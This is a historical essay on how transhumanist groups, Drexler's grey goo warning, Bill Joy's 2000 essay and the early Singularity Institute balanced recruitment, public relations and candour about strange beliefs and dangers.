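Those links are the main difference between what Burch did and what Sandberg had condemned. The cults Sandberg had in mind keep their secret teachings from beginners until they have joined and committed themselves. Burch's visitors could read everything right away, for free and without making any commitment. By that standard, introducing ideas gradually is not concealment, much as teachers aren't hiding calculus when they start with arithmetic.

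However, a student can look at the syllabus, whereas Burch's visitors may not have known there was more to come. Those who didn't follow the links left with a positive view of medical technology, which Burch counted as a positive view of transhumanism. He had chosen not to mention abolishing the government, so their approval didn't extend to that. Introducing the ideas gradually is therefore most honest toward the people who read furthest. Future transhumanists, the first of Sandberg's groups, will eventually learn the rest, but passive supporters probably won't, because they don't usually keep reading.

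Sandberg's advice to let people discover the implications for themselves has a similar weakness, since the speaker knows where the conversation is meant to lead and the listener doesn't. A transhumanist could avoid most of this problem by saying at the start that he also believes much stranger things and is happy to discuss them. That would put off some listeners, though probably fewer than opening with talk of planet-sized brains.

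A more serious problem for anyone who wants to warn people is that this method leaves the dangers until late. Extropians disagreed about how safe the future would be. Den Otter (1998), a subscriber who wanted transhumanists to prepare for disaster, wrote that many of them saw a considerable chance of things going very wrong within the coming decades. Someone who had only got as far as wearable computers would have heard nothing about this. Sandberg's essay was partly a response to list members who talked about fortified islands and surviving the collapse of computer systems in 2000, which he thought made the movement look like a cult. He had a point about the islands, but people who hear only the most acceptable ideas will not learn that the speaker thinks they may be in danger.

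### The proposal for a private list

Den Otter preferred to divide the audience. The opportunity came on 29 May, when More (1998) announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* that the Institute would split its list. One list would be open to everybody, including opponents of Extropian ideas. The other would be for paying members, who could discuss ideas in depth and plan how to spread them without debating the basics again. More did not present the split as a way to protect the movement's image.

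The next day den Otter (1998) defended a proposal for another, more restricted list, a "free zone" where committed transhumanists could say anything without worrying about public relations, and where no journalist could lurk in search of a scandal. Paul Hughes asked who would decide which people were worthy of an invitation, and said that an existing invitation-only list had become intelligent but "completely inbred". Den Otter agreed with this criticism and said members should go "backstage" only when they absolutely had to.

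Alex Bokov (1998) then drew a conclusion about the open list. If people could speak freely in private, the public list would have to improve its public relations, and anyone who belonged to both should always show it in the best possible light. Bokov suggested that when well-meaning newcomers started threads on "grey goo" or on cloning for transplants, members could privately encourage them to take the discussion to the private list. (Grey goo is the imagined destruction of life by tiny machines that copy themselves without limit.)

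This was one subscriber's suggestion, and there is no sign that it became a rule. It would have produced the two images that Sandberg had called dishonest a year earlier. One of the subjects Bokov wanted to move out of sight was grey goo, a way in which nanotechnology might kill everyone. He may simply have thought the idea was far-fetched and made the list look silly. But outsiders who read the open list could not have known how seriously transhumanists took the danger, and the people most eager to build nanomachines would have discussed it among themselves.

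But den Otter made a good argument for frankness in a reply to Sandberg that July. He said that if subscribers wrote only what most people would find acceptable, their discussions would be rather lame. He also pointed out that search engines brought up dozens of the list's posts on almost any topic, which was great advertising unless the post was an embarrassing one. A subscriber called Dwayne (1998) was disturbed to learn that the whole internet could read his messages, and said he might have written things he wouldn't want the general public to know. People who learn they have an audience may become less candid, which makes the public record a worse guide to what they think.

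Dwayne opposed restricted lists because he expected their members to get bored with each other. Den Otter had already conceded that even proposing such a list was bad PR. In February 1999, another subscriber quoted his message and objected that information is for everyone. Any member can leak a private list, and readers will assume that the leaked messages show what the group really thinks.

The Extropians' mailing list was once private. In June 1999 Yudkowsky quoted Harvey Newstrom, a longer-standing subscriber, who recalled that in its early days only paying members could join and they could not copy posts to anyone else. Opening the list brought in new people but also made every careless remark public. Max More wrote the same month that he was uncomfortable with people seeing the open list as the Institute's main one, because it lacked the quality and civility he wanted. He considered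 replacing it with a list under another name that allowed almost anything.

### Is all publicity good?

A bad image matters less to a movement that needs only a few enthusiasts, provided they hear about the movement. In April 1998 den Otter wrote that the Extropians should recruit for the time being, since any movement needs money and people. But he suggested accepting that transhumanism was for "the enlightened few" and doing more for existing members. Sandberg compared the choice to two reproductive strategies in animals, having many offspring or having few and investing heavily in each.

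More had made a similar argument two years earlier. In August 1996 a subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, worried that the public had come to see Extropians as sinister, and the discussion turned to an unflattering book by the critic Mark Dery. More (1996), in *Re: Extropianism in the media*, replied that a *Wired* article about the Extropians had brought him over 400 e-mails, nearly all of them ranging from curious to wildly enthusiastic. He thought hostile coverage could help too, because he had many times seen negative stories about cryonics lead people to get in touch to check the facts for themselves.

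Four hundred messages was a lot for an organisation of that size, and there is no particular reason to doubt the number. But *Wired* was a magazine for technology enthusiasts, and readers who thought the Extropians were ridiculous had no reason to write and say so. More didn't say how many of the 400 joined, and the outside counts, about 360 members in early 1995 and fewer than 500 in mid-1997, are too rough to show whether the publicity made any difference. More's evidence about hostile coverage is a poor guide for a campaign that needs broad support, because it came from cryonics, which needs very few customers.

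Subscribers to the list were still arguing in 2000 about how to present their ideas to outsiders, after someone there had apparently talked about "raping the planets". Michael Lorrey said that opponents would misrepresent transhumanists however well they behaved. Sandberg (2000) replied that there was no need to help them. The movement could expose an invented quotation, he argued, but would find it much harder to deal with a real one from a public list. He thought that official statements such as the Extropian Principles helped, because members could cite them to show that a foolish remark did not represent the movement, though this was hard work when there were many such remarks to quote.

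Burkhead had also raised a problem that better public relations could not solve. He was disturbed by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who expected machines to surpass human beings and perhaps replace them, and he asked what people should do about someone whose ideas might lead to billions of deaths. More told him to keep things in perspective, since Moravec was not plotting to kill anyone and his scenario was, in More's view, quite unlikely. If it happened, people could choose to become posthuman. Those who refused might eventually be "consumed", or the machines might leave for space. People who stayed human would risk dying out, More wrote, but this was "any human's fate anyway in a few decades".

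More was right that predicting a disaster is different from planning one. His last remark is much less convincing because it overlooks Parfit's point about the generations that extinction would prevent. More did acknowledge the risk, saying that he wanted people to upgrade themselves to make the "nasty possibilities" less likely. But he still made the possible end of the human species sound like ordinary mortality, and he was writing to fellow enthusiasts on their own list, where he had no outsiders to win over.

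## What happened when warnings about nanotechnology reached the public?

Alex Bokov wanted newcomers to discuss grey goo in private, but the warning about it had been in print since 1986. It came from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had done more than almost anyone to get people excited about nanotechnology. The warning later reached Bill Joy, who had a much bigger audience, and then environmental campaigners and newspapers. By 2004 Drexler was trying to talk the public out of worrying about grey goo.

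### Drexler's warning

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced readers to assemblers, molecular machines that would follow a program to build almost anything from simple chemicals. He expected them to bring cheap goods, lasting health and settlements in space.

An assembler could also build another assembler, which would make production cheap and accidents frightening. If a machine and each of its copies took 1,000 seconds to replicate, 36 doublings would produce about 69 billion machines in ten hours. They would slow down once they ran short of energy or materials, but Drexler worried about machines that could get both from the living world. He wrote that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to eat almost anything, could spread like pollen and turn all life to dust within days. According to Drexler, people who followed nanotechnology already called this the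 "gray goo problem", though he noted that the machines might be neither grey nor gooey.

Drexler advocated nanotechnology but published this warning because, as he recalled in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he feared that people would fall in love with benefits such as a cure for cancer and ignore the dangers. The book itself suggests that he also did so because he thought nobody could stop the technology. If some researchers held back, others would carry on, and a ban in the democracies would give the lead to a more repressive state. Inspectors could not verify a worldwide ban on microscopic machines, and enforcing one by war would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons. So Drexler wanted the democracies to stay ahead and build "active shields", automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators much as an immune system fights germs. The public would have had no reason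 to pay for these shields if it had never heard of the replicators.

Drexler also thought about how his message might go wrong. He predicted that ideas would "split up as they travel". People who heard that nanotechnology was dangerous, but not that it was inevitable, would waste their efforts on local bans. People who heard both but knew nothing about shields would despair. He worried less that people would hear about nanotechnology but not its dangers, because the world had grown wary of technology.

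This framing was hopeful, but the remedy was as speculative as the threat. Readers who believed in the replicators but not in the shields saw a danger with no credible defense against it.

In a 1990 afterword to the book, Drexler said he now considered its passage on runaway accidents misleading, because nobody had much incentive to build a replicator that could survive in the wild. He explained that a car needs petrol, oil and brake fluid, and no accident could enable it to live on tree sap. Similarly, a replicator designed for a vat of special chemicals could not survive outside it. He wrote that the enormous problem was "not one of accidents, but of abuse". His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) turned to designs that looked nothing like microbes. But a correction at the back of later editions was never likely to reach as many people as the original image.

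He complained in the same afterword that people thought he was promoting nanotechnology, when he was trying to promote an understanding of it. The confusion was understandable, because he then argued for starting serious development soon, on the grounds that early progress would be slow and leave more time for debate.

The public discussion had begun without much scrutiny of the technology. When *Whole Earth Review* printed a technical critique by the journalist Garfinkel (1990), people had, according to the introduction, been arguing about the consequences of nanotechnology as if it were bound to arrive. Most chemists and physicists were still unconvinced at the end of the decade. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a conference that Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, held in November 1998. About 300 people attended and a Nobel laureate gave the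 keynote, but few experimenters believed in assemblers, and many preferred to ignore Drexler's ideas, which they considered a distraction.

### Bill Joy's essay

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He had read Drexler's book in the 1980s and found it calming, because the prospect of abundance made him feel less pressure to solve so many problems in the present. He knew there were dangers, and said so at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 another physicist told him that molecule-sized electronic components had become practical. Joy went back to the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He had remembered its promise much better than its warning. This is only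 one reader's recollection, but it is an example of the split that had worried Drexler less.

*Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy's cover story for *Wired* in April 2000, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but the new technologies might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. They could also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely to come within 20 years. He quoted Drexler's passage about artificial bacteria and added that grey goo could result from a simple laboratory accident. He also reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil,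 a self-described optimist, gave humanity a better than even chance of making it through.

Joy distrusted Drexler's shields because he thought one strong enough to protect all life might attack it by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. The only realistic alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which led to the 1972 treaty. As Joy told it, the United States had realised these weapons were hard to invent but easy for terrorists and hostile governments to copy.

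He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify this time. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and there was no clear line between civilian and military uses. Inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists would need the courage to report colleagues.

The precedent is weaker than Joy made it seem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Governments were also giving up a weapon, whereas Joy was asking people to give up possible medicines. His remark about a laboratory accident repeated the claim Drexler had corrected ten years earlier. But his argument about knowledge did not depend on grey goo, because he feared that someone might deliberately engineer a plague, which could be done without assemblers.

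### The Extropians' reply

On 13 March 2000, before most of the Extropian list had read Joy's essay, a subscriber called M. E. Smith predicted that an overwhelming majority would share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity. Another subscriber replied that the end of humanity could mean two quite different things. Extropians would not want grey goo or a biological accident to wipe everyone out, this subscriber said, but they accepted that human beings might change a great deal over the next century and might even stop being biological. The same subscriber acknowledged that many people would find such a change no better than extinction.

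Some Extropians went further and agreed with Hans Moravec, who thought it would be acceptable for robots to replace us because they would be our "mind children". The subscriber had some sympathy for this view and suspected that people who wanted to resist such successors were merely obeying their genes.

An Extropian and a newspaper reader could both say they opposed human extinction and still disagree about whether a world populated only by robots would count as extinction. If the Extropian said extinction was unlikely, the reader would need to ask what the Extropian meant by the word before feeling reassured.

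In May, Max More answered Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered medicine, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are fairly easy to detect. If only responsible countries held back, the most dangerous people would gain the advantage. More accepted some narrower limits, such as designing nanomachines to stop working without a scarce ingredient, but he knew that reckless developers would ignore them. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences.

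He also objected that relinquishment was unethical, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. This phrase has the same weakness as his 1996 remark that everyone would die in a few decades anyway.

More accused Joy of frightening a public that was already unreasonably afraid, and of saying too little about the benefits, although Joy had mentioned cures for cancer, cheap solar power and a cleaner environment. He also scolded Joy for not doing his reading, but himself misdescribed the essay's opening scene, turning a conversation between Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle into one between Kurzweil and Moravec. His complaint that Joy had ignored years of work on safety by the Foresight Institute was better justified. More also credited Joy with courage and hoped the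 essay might start a useful discussion.

Both men relied on inventions that did not exist. Nobody had built an assembler that could destroy life or used one to cure a disease. More treated the predicted harms with much greater suspicion than the predicted cures.

However, More wrote openly that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate. He left this out of the press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), where he told journalists that relinquishment was unethical and would not help people survive. He directed them to the full response on the Institute's website, but anyone who stopped at the press release, like the visitors to Greg Burch's chatroom who ignored the links, would have thought the dispute was mainly about how to stay alive.

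The list was still discussing Joy in January 2001. Butler (2001), in *Gray Goo discussion*, called grey goo "a very powerful image" but thought that modified organisms were a much likelier threat, because living things can already reproduce. He proposed calling something that attacked animals "red goo" and something that attacked plants "green goo". In his reply, More had dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI.

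Butler complained that Joy had written as if it were still the 1980s. His correspondent John Marlow was far more alarmed and thought that prominent people who played down the danger were insane. But even Marlow thought relinquishment, Joy's remedy, was so clearly impossible that there was no need to debate whether it was desirable. Most Americans had responded in much the same way to the atomic scientists in 1946, accepting their warning but rejecting their remedy.

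### Campaigners, newspapers and working scientists

In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a halt to nanotechnology research until someone had assessed its effects on the environment. One of its main concerns was nanoparticles, extremely small grains of material that cannot copy themselves but that manufacturers were already making. Early studies suggested they might spread through the environment and do some harm inside the body.

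Journalists and editors soon mixed the two subjects. That autumn the Foresight Institute complained about a digest of a *Financial Times* article on fears of nanoparticle pollution. The digest had added doomsday scenarios about nanobots and named Drexler, along with Joy, as an opponent of nanotechnology. The same year Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about murderous swarms of tiny robots. *University of Toronto Magazine* notes that many people have argued that the association between nanotechnology and grey goo is unfair.

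In April 2003 the *Mail on Sunday* reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The following year he wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. The ETC Group had begun using "green goo" to mean new forms of life that combined nanotechnology with biotechnology, a different danger from Butler's. At a meeting the group held in Brussels in June 2003, one activist argued that companies could make potatoes out of nanorobots, which would threaten traditional farming.

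Researchers who gave public lectures had grown tired of questions about grey goo and feared that nanotechnology would go the way of genetically modified crops, which European consumers had rejected. Telling people that there was no danger was unlikely to work, because British officials had given similar assurances about mad cow disease before it was found to kill people. Some scientists instead argued that nanotechnology was only an extension of ordinary chemistry and physics. This was hard to believe from a field whose spokespeople had spent years promising a revolution in medicine and industry. People who believed those promises could reasonably conclude that something so powerful might also do a lot of damage.

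In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, published in July 2004, dealt mainly with nanoparticles and recommended avoiding their release into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more about the effects.

### The 2004 revision

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of a small group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004. They wanted to keep the rapid growth in production that had made assemblers attractive but get rid of the free-roaming machines.

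In their design, simple robot arms would be fixed inside a factory small enough to fit on a desk. The arms would assemble tiny parts, and other machinery would join these into larger ones. The factory would need a supply of purified chemicals and could not move around to gather its own. An arm removed from the factory would be useless. A factory could make parts for another factory, so production could double repeatedly, but only while people kept supplying the materials.

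Phoenix and Drexler concluded that manufacturers would not need self-replicating nanomachines, and that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one. They accepted that somebody might build one on purpose, but thought it would take a lot of difficult work for little reward. They were more worried that nanotechnology factories could produce powerful ordinary weapons in huge quantities and set off an arms race.

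The paper contained good news about accidents and bad news about war, and the three organisations that publicised it emphasised different parts. The Institute of Physics, which published the journal, used the headline *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), and the Foresight Institute used *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's announcement, which Treder (2004) circulated in *Grey Goo in Perspective*, began by warning that grey goo was distracting people from more serious risks. A journalist who saw only the first headline might well have expected a story about a scientist admitting he had been wrong to worry.

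Some coverage was both alarming and reassuring. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then two sentences later as describing a far more serious danger from weapons. He regretted the name "grey goo", which he thought was too catchy. He also wished he had started describing desktop factories sooner, since a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet is hard to fear. But he did not regret the warning itself, and still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks.

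In a later comment, *No gooey nonsense*, Drexler (2008) overcorrected by describing the popular scenarios as fantasies that had grown out of a few quite different statements in his first book. Newspapers and novelists had certainly embellished them, but the book did warn that replicators could destroy all life in a matter of days, and Joy had quoted that warning accurately.

### Three claims about replicators

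Much of the confusion came from treating three claims as one:

- It is physically possible to build a machine that copies itself out of natural materials and runs wild.
- Molecular manufacturing needs machines of this kind.
- Such machines are the main danger of nanotechnology.

Drexler defended the first claim throughout. The chemist Richard Smalley rejected the idea of assemblers. Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had credited Drexler's books with a tremendous effect on the field, but he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put individual atoms in place. If Smalley was right, the grey goo Drexler had described was impossible, and so were the cures and desktop factories.

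Whether factories need replicators affects how likely an accident is. If every factory contained billions of them, a single design error might let some escape, but if no factory needs them, somebody has to set out to build one. Drexler's early proposals relied on replicators, so readers in 1986 had reason to worry about accidents. By 2004 he had dropped replicators from his engineering plans, and journalists wrongly treated this change as a discovery that replicators could not exist.

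People could reject the third claim for different reasons. Butler was more worried about modified organisms, Phoenix and Drexler about an arms race, and the British academies about nanoparticles. None of them had to believe that grey goo was impossible. Someone could also consistently say that an accident was very unlikely and that nanotechnology was still extremely dangerous, though this was hard to fit into a headline.

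### Did grey goo crowd out other risks?

Drexler thought the image had diverted attention from more important problems, and there is some evidence that it did so among people working on nanotechnology safety. The Foresight Institute had drawn up guidelines for developers, following the example of biologists. After the attacks of September 2001, The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, an article addressed to Foresight's supporters, acknowledged that these guidelines mostly dealt with accidents and that it was time to start working seriously to prevent deliberate abuse. Drexler had identified abuse as the real problem 11 years earlier, but this small community, with limited time, had worked first on the danger he considered less important.

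The image of grey goo also seems to have damaged Drexler's standing with scientists. The Foresight Institute's *Part I*, an introduction to his ideas, calls it a "major impediment" to getting many scientists to take his proposal seriously, because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible. Drexler accused the leaders of American nanoscience of being "in denial" about where the field was heading. But researchers had also been put off by his association with cryonics and his habit of insisting that there was only one side to the debate, and many doubted that assemblers would work at all, so they might have ignored him even if he had never mentioned grey goo.

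There is less reason to think that grey goo prevented the public from hearing about other risks. The ETC Group campaigned about nanoparticles while the newspapers were full of tiny robots, and the British academies made nanoparticles their main subject. Perhaps the publicity even helped, by making politicians pay attention to a field they would otherwise have left to specialists. But experienced campaigners were already looking for the next technology to oppose after genetically modified crops, so they might have managed without it. (Researchers have since run experiments on a similar worry about AI, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.)

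Some people probably analysed runaway replicators only because of the image. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast replicators could consume the living world, which he described as a first attempt at a quantitative analysis. The paper dates from April 2000, within weeks of Joy's essay, and quotes Drexler's original warning, so either Joy or Drexler may have prompted it. Such analysis was useful if replicators were a serious danger, but otherwise it was more effort spent on the wrong problem.

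It is also doubtful that the danger Drexler preferred to discuss, an arms race with desktop factories, was any better founded than grey goo. It depends on somebody being able to build the factories, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no consensus that the technology was feasible and little explicit academic attention to it. Nanoparticles were already in production, so scientists could measure their effects. The complaint in 2004 that grey goo was distracting people from real hazards was therefore much stronger if it referred to nanoparticles than if it referred to Drexler's arms race.

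Drexler suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have been a better name because it would have attracted less notice. It would also have been more accurate. But he had published the warning to make people who were excited about nanotechnology think about its dangers, and he did not explain how a less noticeable name would have done that.

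## How did the SL4 list and the Singularity Institute weigh recruitment against candour?

K. Eric Drexler had published his warning because he feared that people would fall in love with nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young subscriber to the Extropian list, felt that way about the Singularity, the futurists' name for the upheaval they expected once machines or enhanced people became smarter than today's humans. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute to help bring it about. Ten years later the Institute was better known for warning that the Singularity could wipe out humanity, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It needed recruits and donors throughout, and its supporters argued for years about whether to make its beliefs sound less strange to attract them.

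### Future shock levels

Yudkowsky published his scale of "future shock levels" in 1999. The writer Alvin Toffler had used the phrase "future shock" in 1970 for the distress people feel when too much changes too quickly. The scale has five levels:

- Level 0: the technology that most people already live with.
- Level 1: virtual reality, or living to be a hundred.
- Level 2: travel between the stars, or medicine that stops people dying of old age.
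- Level 3: nanotechnology, uploading, and machines as intelligent as people.
- Level 4: the Singularity, with minds far beyond human ones.

Readers soon began using the levels to describe which ideas fascinated someone. In October 2000 Yudkowsky explained that he had meant them to describe which ideas a person could consider calmly. Someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". By this measure, he joked, New Age believers were at about minus 3, because pyramids could still impress them. But he accepted that his audience had changed the meaning, and said he should probably revise the document.

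Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, called the scale, or one very like it, "a key tool of memetic engineering", meaning the design of ideas that spread easily. It told readers that they had probably found their own level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones looked flaky. A speaker could use the scale in the same way to avoid boring or losing listeners. Foresight also suggested moving people up the scale by choosing words carefully, and thought that level 4 ideas in particular could be made friendlier to newcomers. It said it did not endorse any level as correct, but there is little reason to move people up a scale unless the top is better.

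This resembles Anders Sandberg's plan to introduce transhumanism gradually, and it raises the question of what the listener has gained by the end. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later essay on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, treated the levels as beliefs and argued it was odd that futurists mostly moved up the scale and seldom down. People who forecast rationally shouldn't be able to predict that their own forecasts will rise, because they could raise them now.

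According to the essay, this is because people picture only the most likely future. Suppose a novice gives a 20% chance to each of four inventions within a century: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. An expert gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both people expect 0.8 inventions on average. But the novice's most likely future contains none of the four, while the expert's contains molecular manufacturing, so the expert seems to be at a higher shock level.

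Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had defined the levels by comfort, not belief. One, a former Singularity enthusiast, was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without thinking it would happen. Another compared climbing the scale to standing at the edge of a cliff every day for a month, which makes people less afraid of heights without teaching them whether the cliff is safe. Similarly, a recruiter who moves someone from level 1 to level 4 has shown only that the person has got used to the ideas. People who stay at level 1 may have seen no good evidence for anything higher, as Sandberg had admitted. Yudkowsky later warned, in *Eutopia is Scary*, against the reasoning "I shock you therefore I'm right".

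### Recruiting for the Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He would admit people who could offer time, brains, influence or money. The movement already had more brains than money, so he would accept any millionaire who thought the subject might be interesting. He banned debate about whether a particular future was desirable in principle. Anyone who doubted that the Singularity was a good idea would have to say so on the Extropian list.

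He took publicity seriously. He wanted subscribers to collect data on how people reacted to the Singularity and share what they had learned from interviews, and he hoped that researchers and popularisers would teach each other to give the public accurate information. But he also asked them to treat posts as semi-confidential, and he welcomed topics too sensitive to discuss in public. His e-mails ended with the disclaimer "I'm not telling you everything I think I know." It was probably half a joke, but unlike Greg Burch's chatroom visitors, his readers could learn from it that he was holding something back.

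His next list, SL4, took its name from the top of the scale. In Yudkowsky (2002), *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he described it as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and said that advanced subjects took priority over repeating the basics. Regular subscribers didn't have to introduce ideas to each other gradually, but anyone could read the archive, so a curious outsider might go straight from level 0 to level 4.

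The Institute got its first real publicity in April 2001, when *Wired*'s news site covered its guidelines for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would want to help people. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) began with the 21-year-old Yudkowsky and his "undeniably unusual pursuit". Yudkowsky liked the headline and the summary. But in the e-mails that McCullagh and Yudkowsky (2001) published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, he complained that the article had too much about him and almost nothing about what the guidelines proposed. He wished it had at least included the idea that friendliness would be "what the AI *wants* to do", because this would have intrigued people and shown them "a little of the future shock".

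Sandberg would have saved the strange part for later. Yudkowsky wanted it near the beginning because he was thinking of a different reader, one who knew cognitive science and might find the idea interesting and look it up. A general reader might have stopped reading there. Yudkowsky expected plenty of hostility and hoped only for enough good reactions to offset it.

He was also candid about the Institute's weaknesses. It had written no code, and he said that it publicised this widely while begging for the money to start. He complained that people then got angry about the lack of code. He also told McCullagh that he was doing this because it gave the best chance available, not necessarily because success was likely.

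That spring, SL4 subscribers were discussing how the Institute should handle the media. On the Extropian list, Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish all his technical notes, including incomplete ones, while people were paying attention. Tymes thought that handling the sudden interest well could make the difference between a friendly Singularity by 2010 and an unfriendly one after 2030, though he put the chance of this at a few per cent at best. He favoured candour for practical reasons, since other people could find mistakes or finish the work only if they could see it.

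### Kurzweil's reassuring Singularity

Most people who had heard of the Singularity had probably heard of it from Ray Kurzweil, the optimistic inventor whom Bill Joy had quoted on humanity's chances. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Vinge and Kurzweil (2002) took questions from the public online on 11 June 2002. Vinge was the science fiction writer who had named the Singularity. Kurzweil expected machines to match and then far surpass human intelligence by 2029. By the mid-2040s, he said, technology would seem to tear the fabric of human understanding. For people who didn't enhance themselves, he said, the superintelligent machines would be "their transcendent servants". He did not see this as an alien invasion, because the machines would emerge from human civilisation. Vinge thought the scenario fairly plausible but said very pessimistic outcomes were possible too.

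Four days later, Yudkowsky (2002) attacked this picture on SL4 in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He was replying to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had credited Kurzweil with helping people understand the Singularity and wanting to keep it from being "polluted" by their fear.

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had adapted his ideas to win arguments. In his view, Kurzweil won when an audience agreed that the Singularity would happen. Saying that somebody's work could bring it sooner or make it safer would have meant admitting that it could come late or go wrong without that work. Kurzweil therefore argued against every such suggestion, and his theory left no room for activism. He also always said that engineers would build AI by copying the brain, because this was easier to defend on television than the claim that researchers might come to understand intelligence in general. Yudkowsky thought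 these constraints had ended up shaping what Kurzweil believed. In the resulting picture, industry produces superintelligent machines as safe luxuries and then carries on at the same pace.

The chat partly supports his claim. When a programmer asked how to help with research leading to the Singularity, Kurzweil replied that it would emerge from thousands of smaller advances. Yudkowsky asked what both men would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil thought the threshold wasn't that clear-cut and suggested telling the team "Respect your elders". Vinge answered that arms races under time pressure were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

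But Yudkowsky was unfair in some details. He quoted Kurzweil as saying that the fabric of understanding would not begin to tear until 2040, but those words came from Yudkowsky's own question. Kurzweil did answer it, saying that the machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. Kurzweil also called an unstoppable engineered pathogen "a grave danger", so he hadn't left out danger altogether, though he had mainly made the machines sound safe. The claim that television had distorted his thinking is a guess, and he may have just believed what he said.

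Even so, Yudkowsky judged that Kurzweil was probably doing more good than harm. Kurzweil was spreading a "safe, sanitized, comparatively unalarming" idea under the name of the Singularity, and people who liked it might search for the word and find the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky would not spread the idea himself. He wrote that Kurzweil was not being dishonest, but that "it would be dishonest for *me* to help spread ideas" that he knew were attractive but untrue.

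There is no contradiction here if honesty depends on what the speaker believes. Kurzweil could sincerely say something that would have been a lie from Yudkowsky. This rule forbids communicators from saying what they believe is false, but it lets them start with mild true claims, such as Sandberg's about wearable computers. It also let the Institute benefit from recruits who had arrived through what Yudkowsky considered a false story, as long as someone else told it. He criticised the story on SL4, which had a public archive, but the list's readers were the people least likely to have believed it.

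On the same day, Martin Moore recommended Kurzweil's writing to the Extropian list as a way for people to learn to accept and welcome change. He told subscribers that they often forgot how few tools the average person had for dealing with such ideas. Kurzweil's books were one such tool, and the Institute had nothing comparable for beginners.

Sharing the word "Singularity" with Kurzweil also caused confusion. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. If a professional science writer could make this mistake, a casual reader who came to the Institute through Kurzweil might never have noticed that its message was different.

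Yudkowsky's refusal also depended on his being right. The large language models of the 2020s came neither from copying the brain nor from a general theory of intelligence, so the dispute over how to build AI looks much less important now than it did to him.

### From hastening the Singularity to warning about it

Yudkowsky's early *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target date and said that 2005 would be better. He was already arguing from danger, since he wanted at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe, but his main advice was to hurry. The Institute later argued on its website that a well-directed effort could bring the transition forward by a few years and save millions of lives. Max More had used much the same argument against Joy.

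The emphasis began to shift toward safety in 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world at all, and Drexler and Goertzel both supplied praise for the front of the book. That April, Yudkowsky told McCullagh that the Institute was doing what it could to make the Singularity safer. Yet in the 2002 post he still scolded Kurzweil for not using his money to accelerate it, and wrote of people who wanted to "accelerate or improve" the Singularity, as if the two aims belonged together.

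Speed and safety can conflict, since an extra year spent on safety is a year's delay. By May 2006 Yudkowsky was "very clear about the dangers", according to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, an outside critic. Some LessWrong readers were later puzzled by the haste of the older text on the website. Others explained that people had once used "Singularity" to mean a good one, and that the Institute itself had taught them to think of a bad one.

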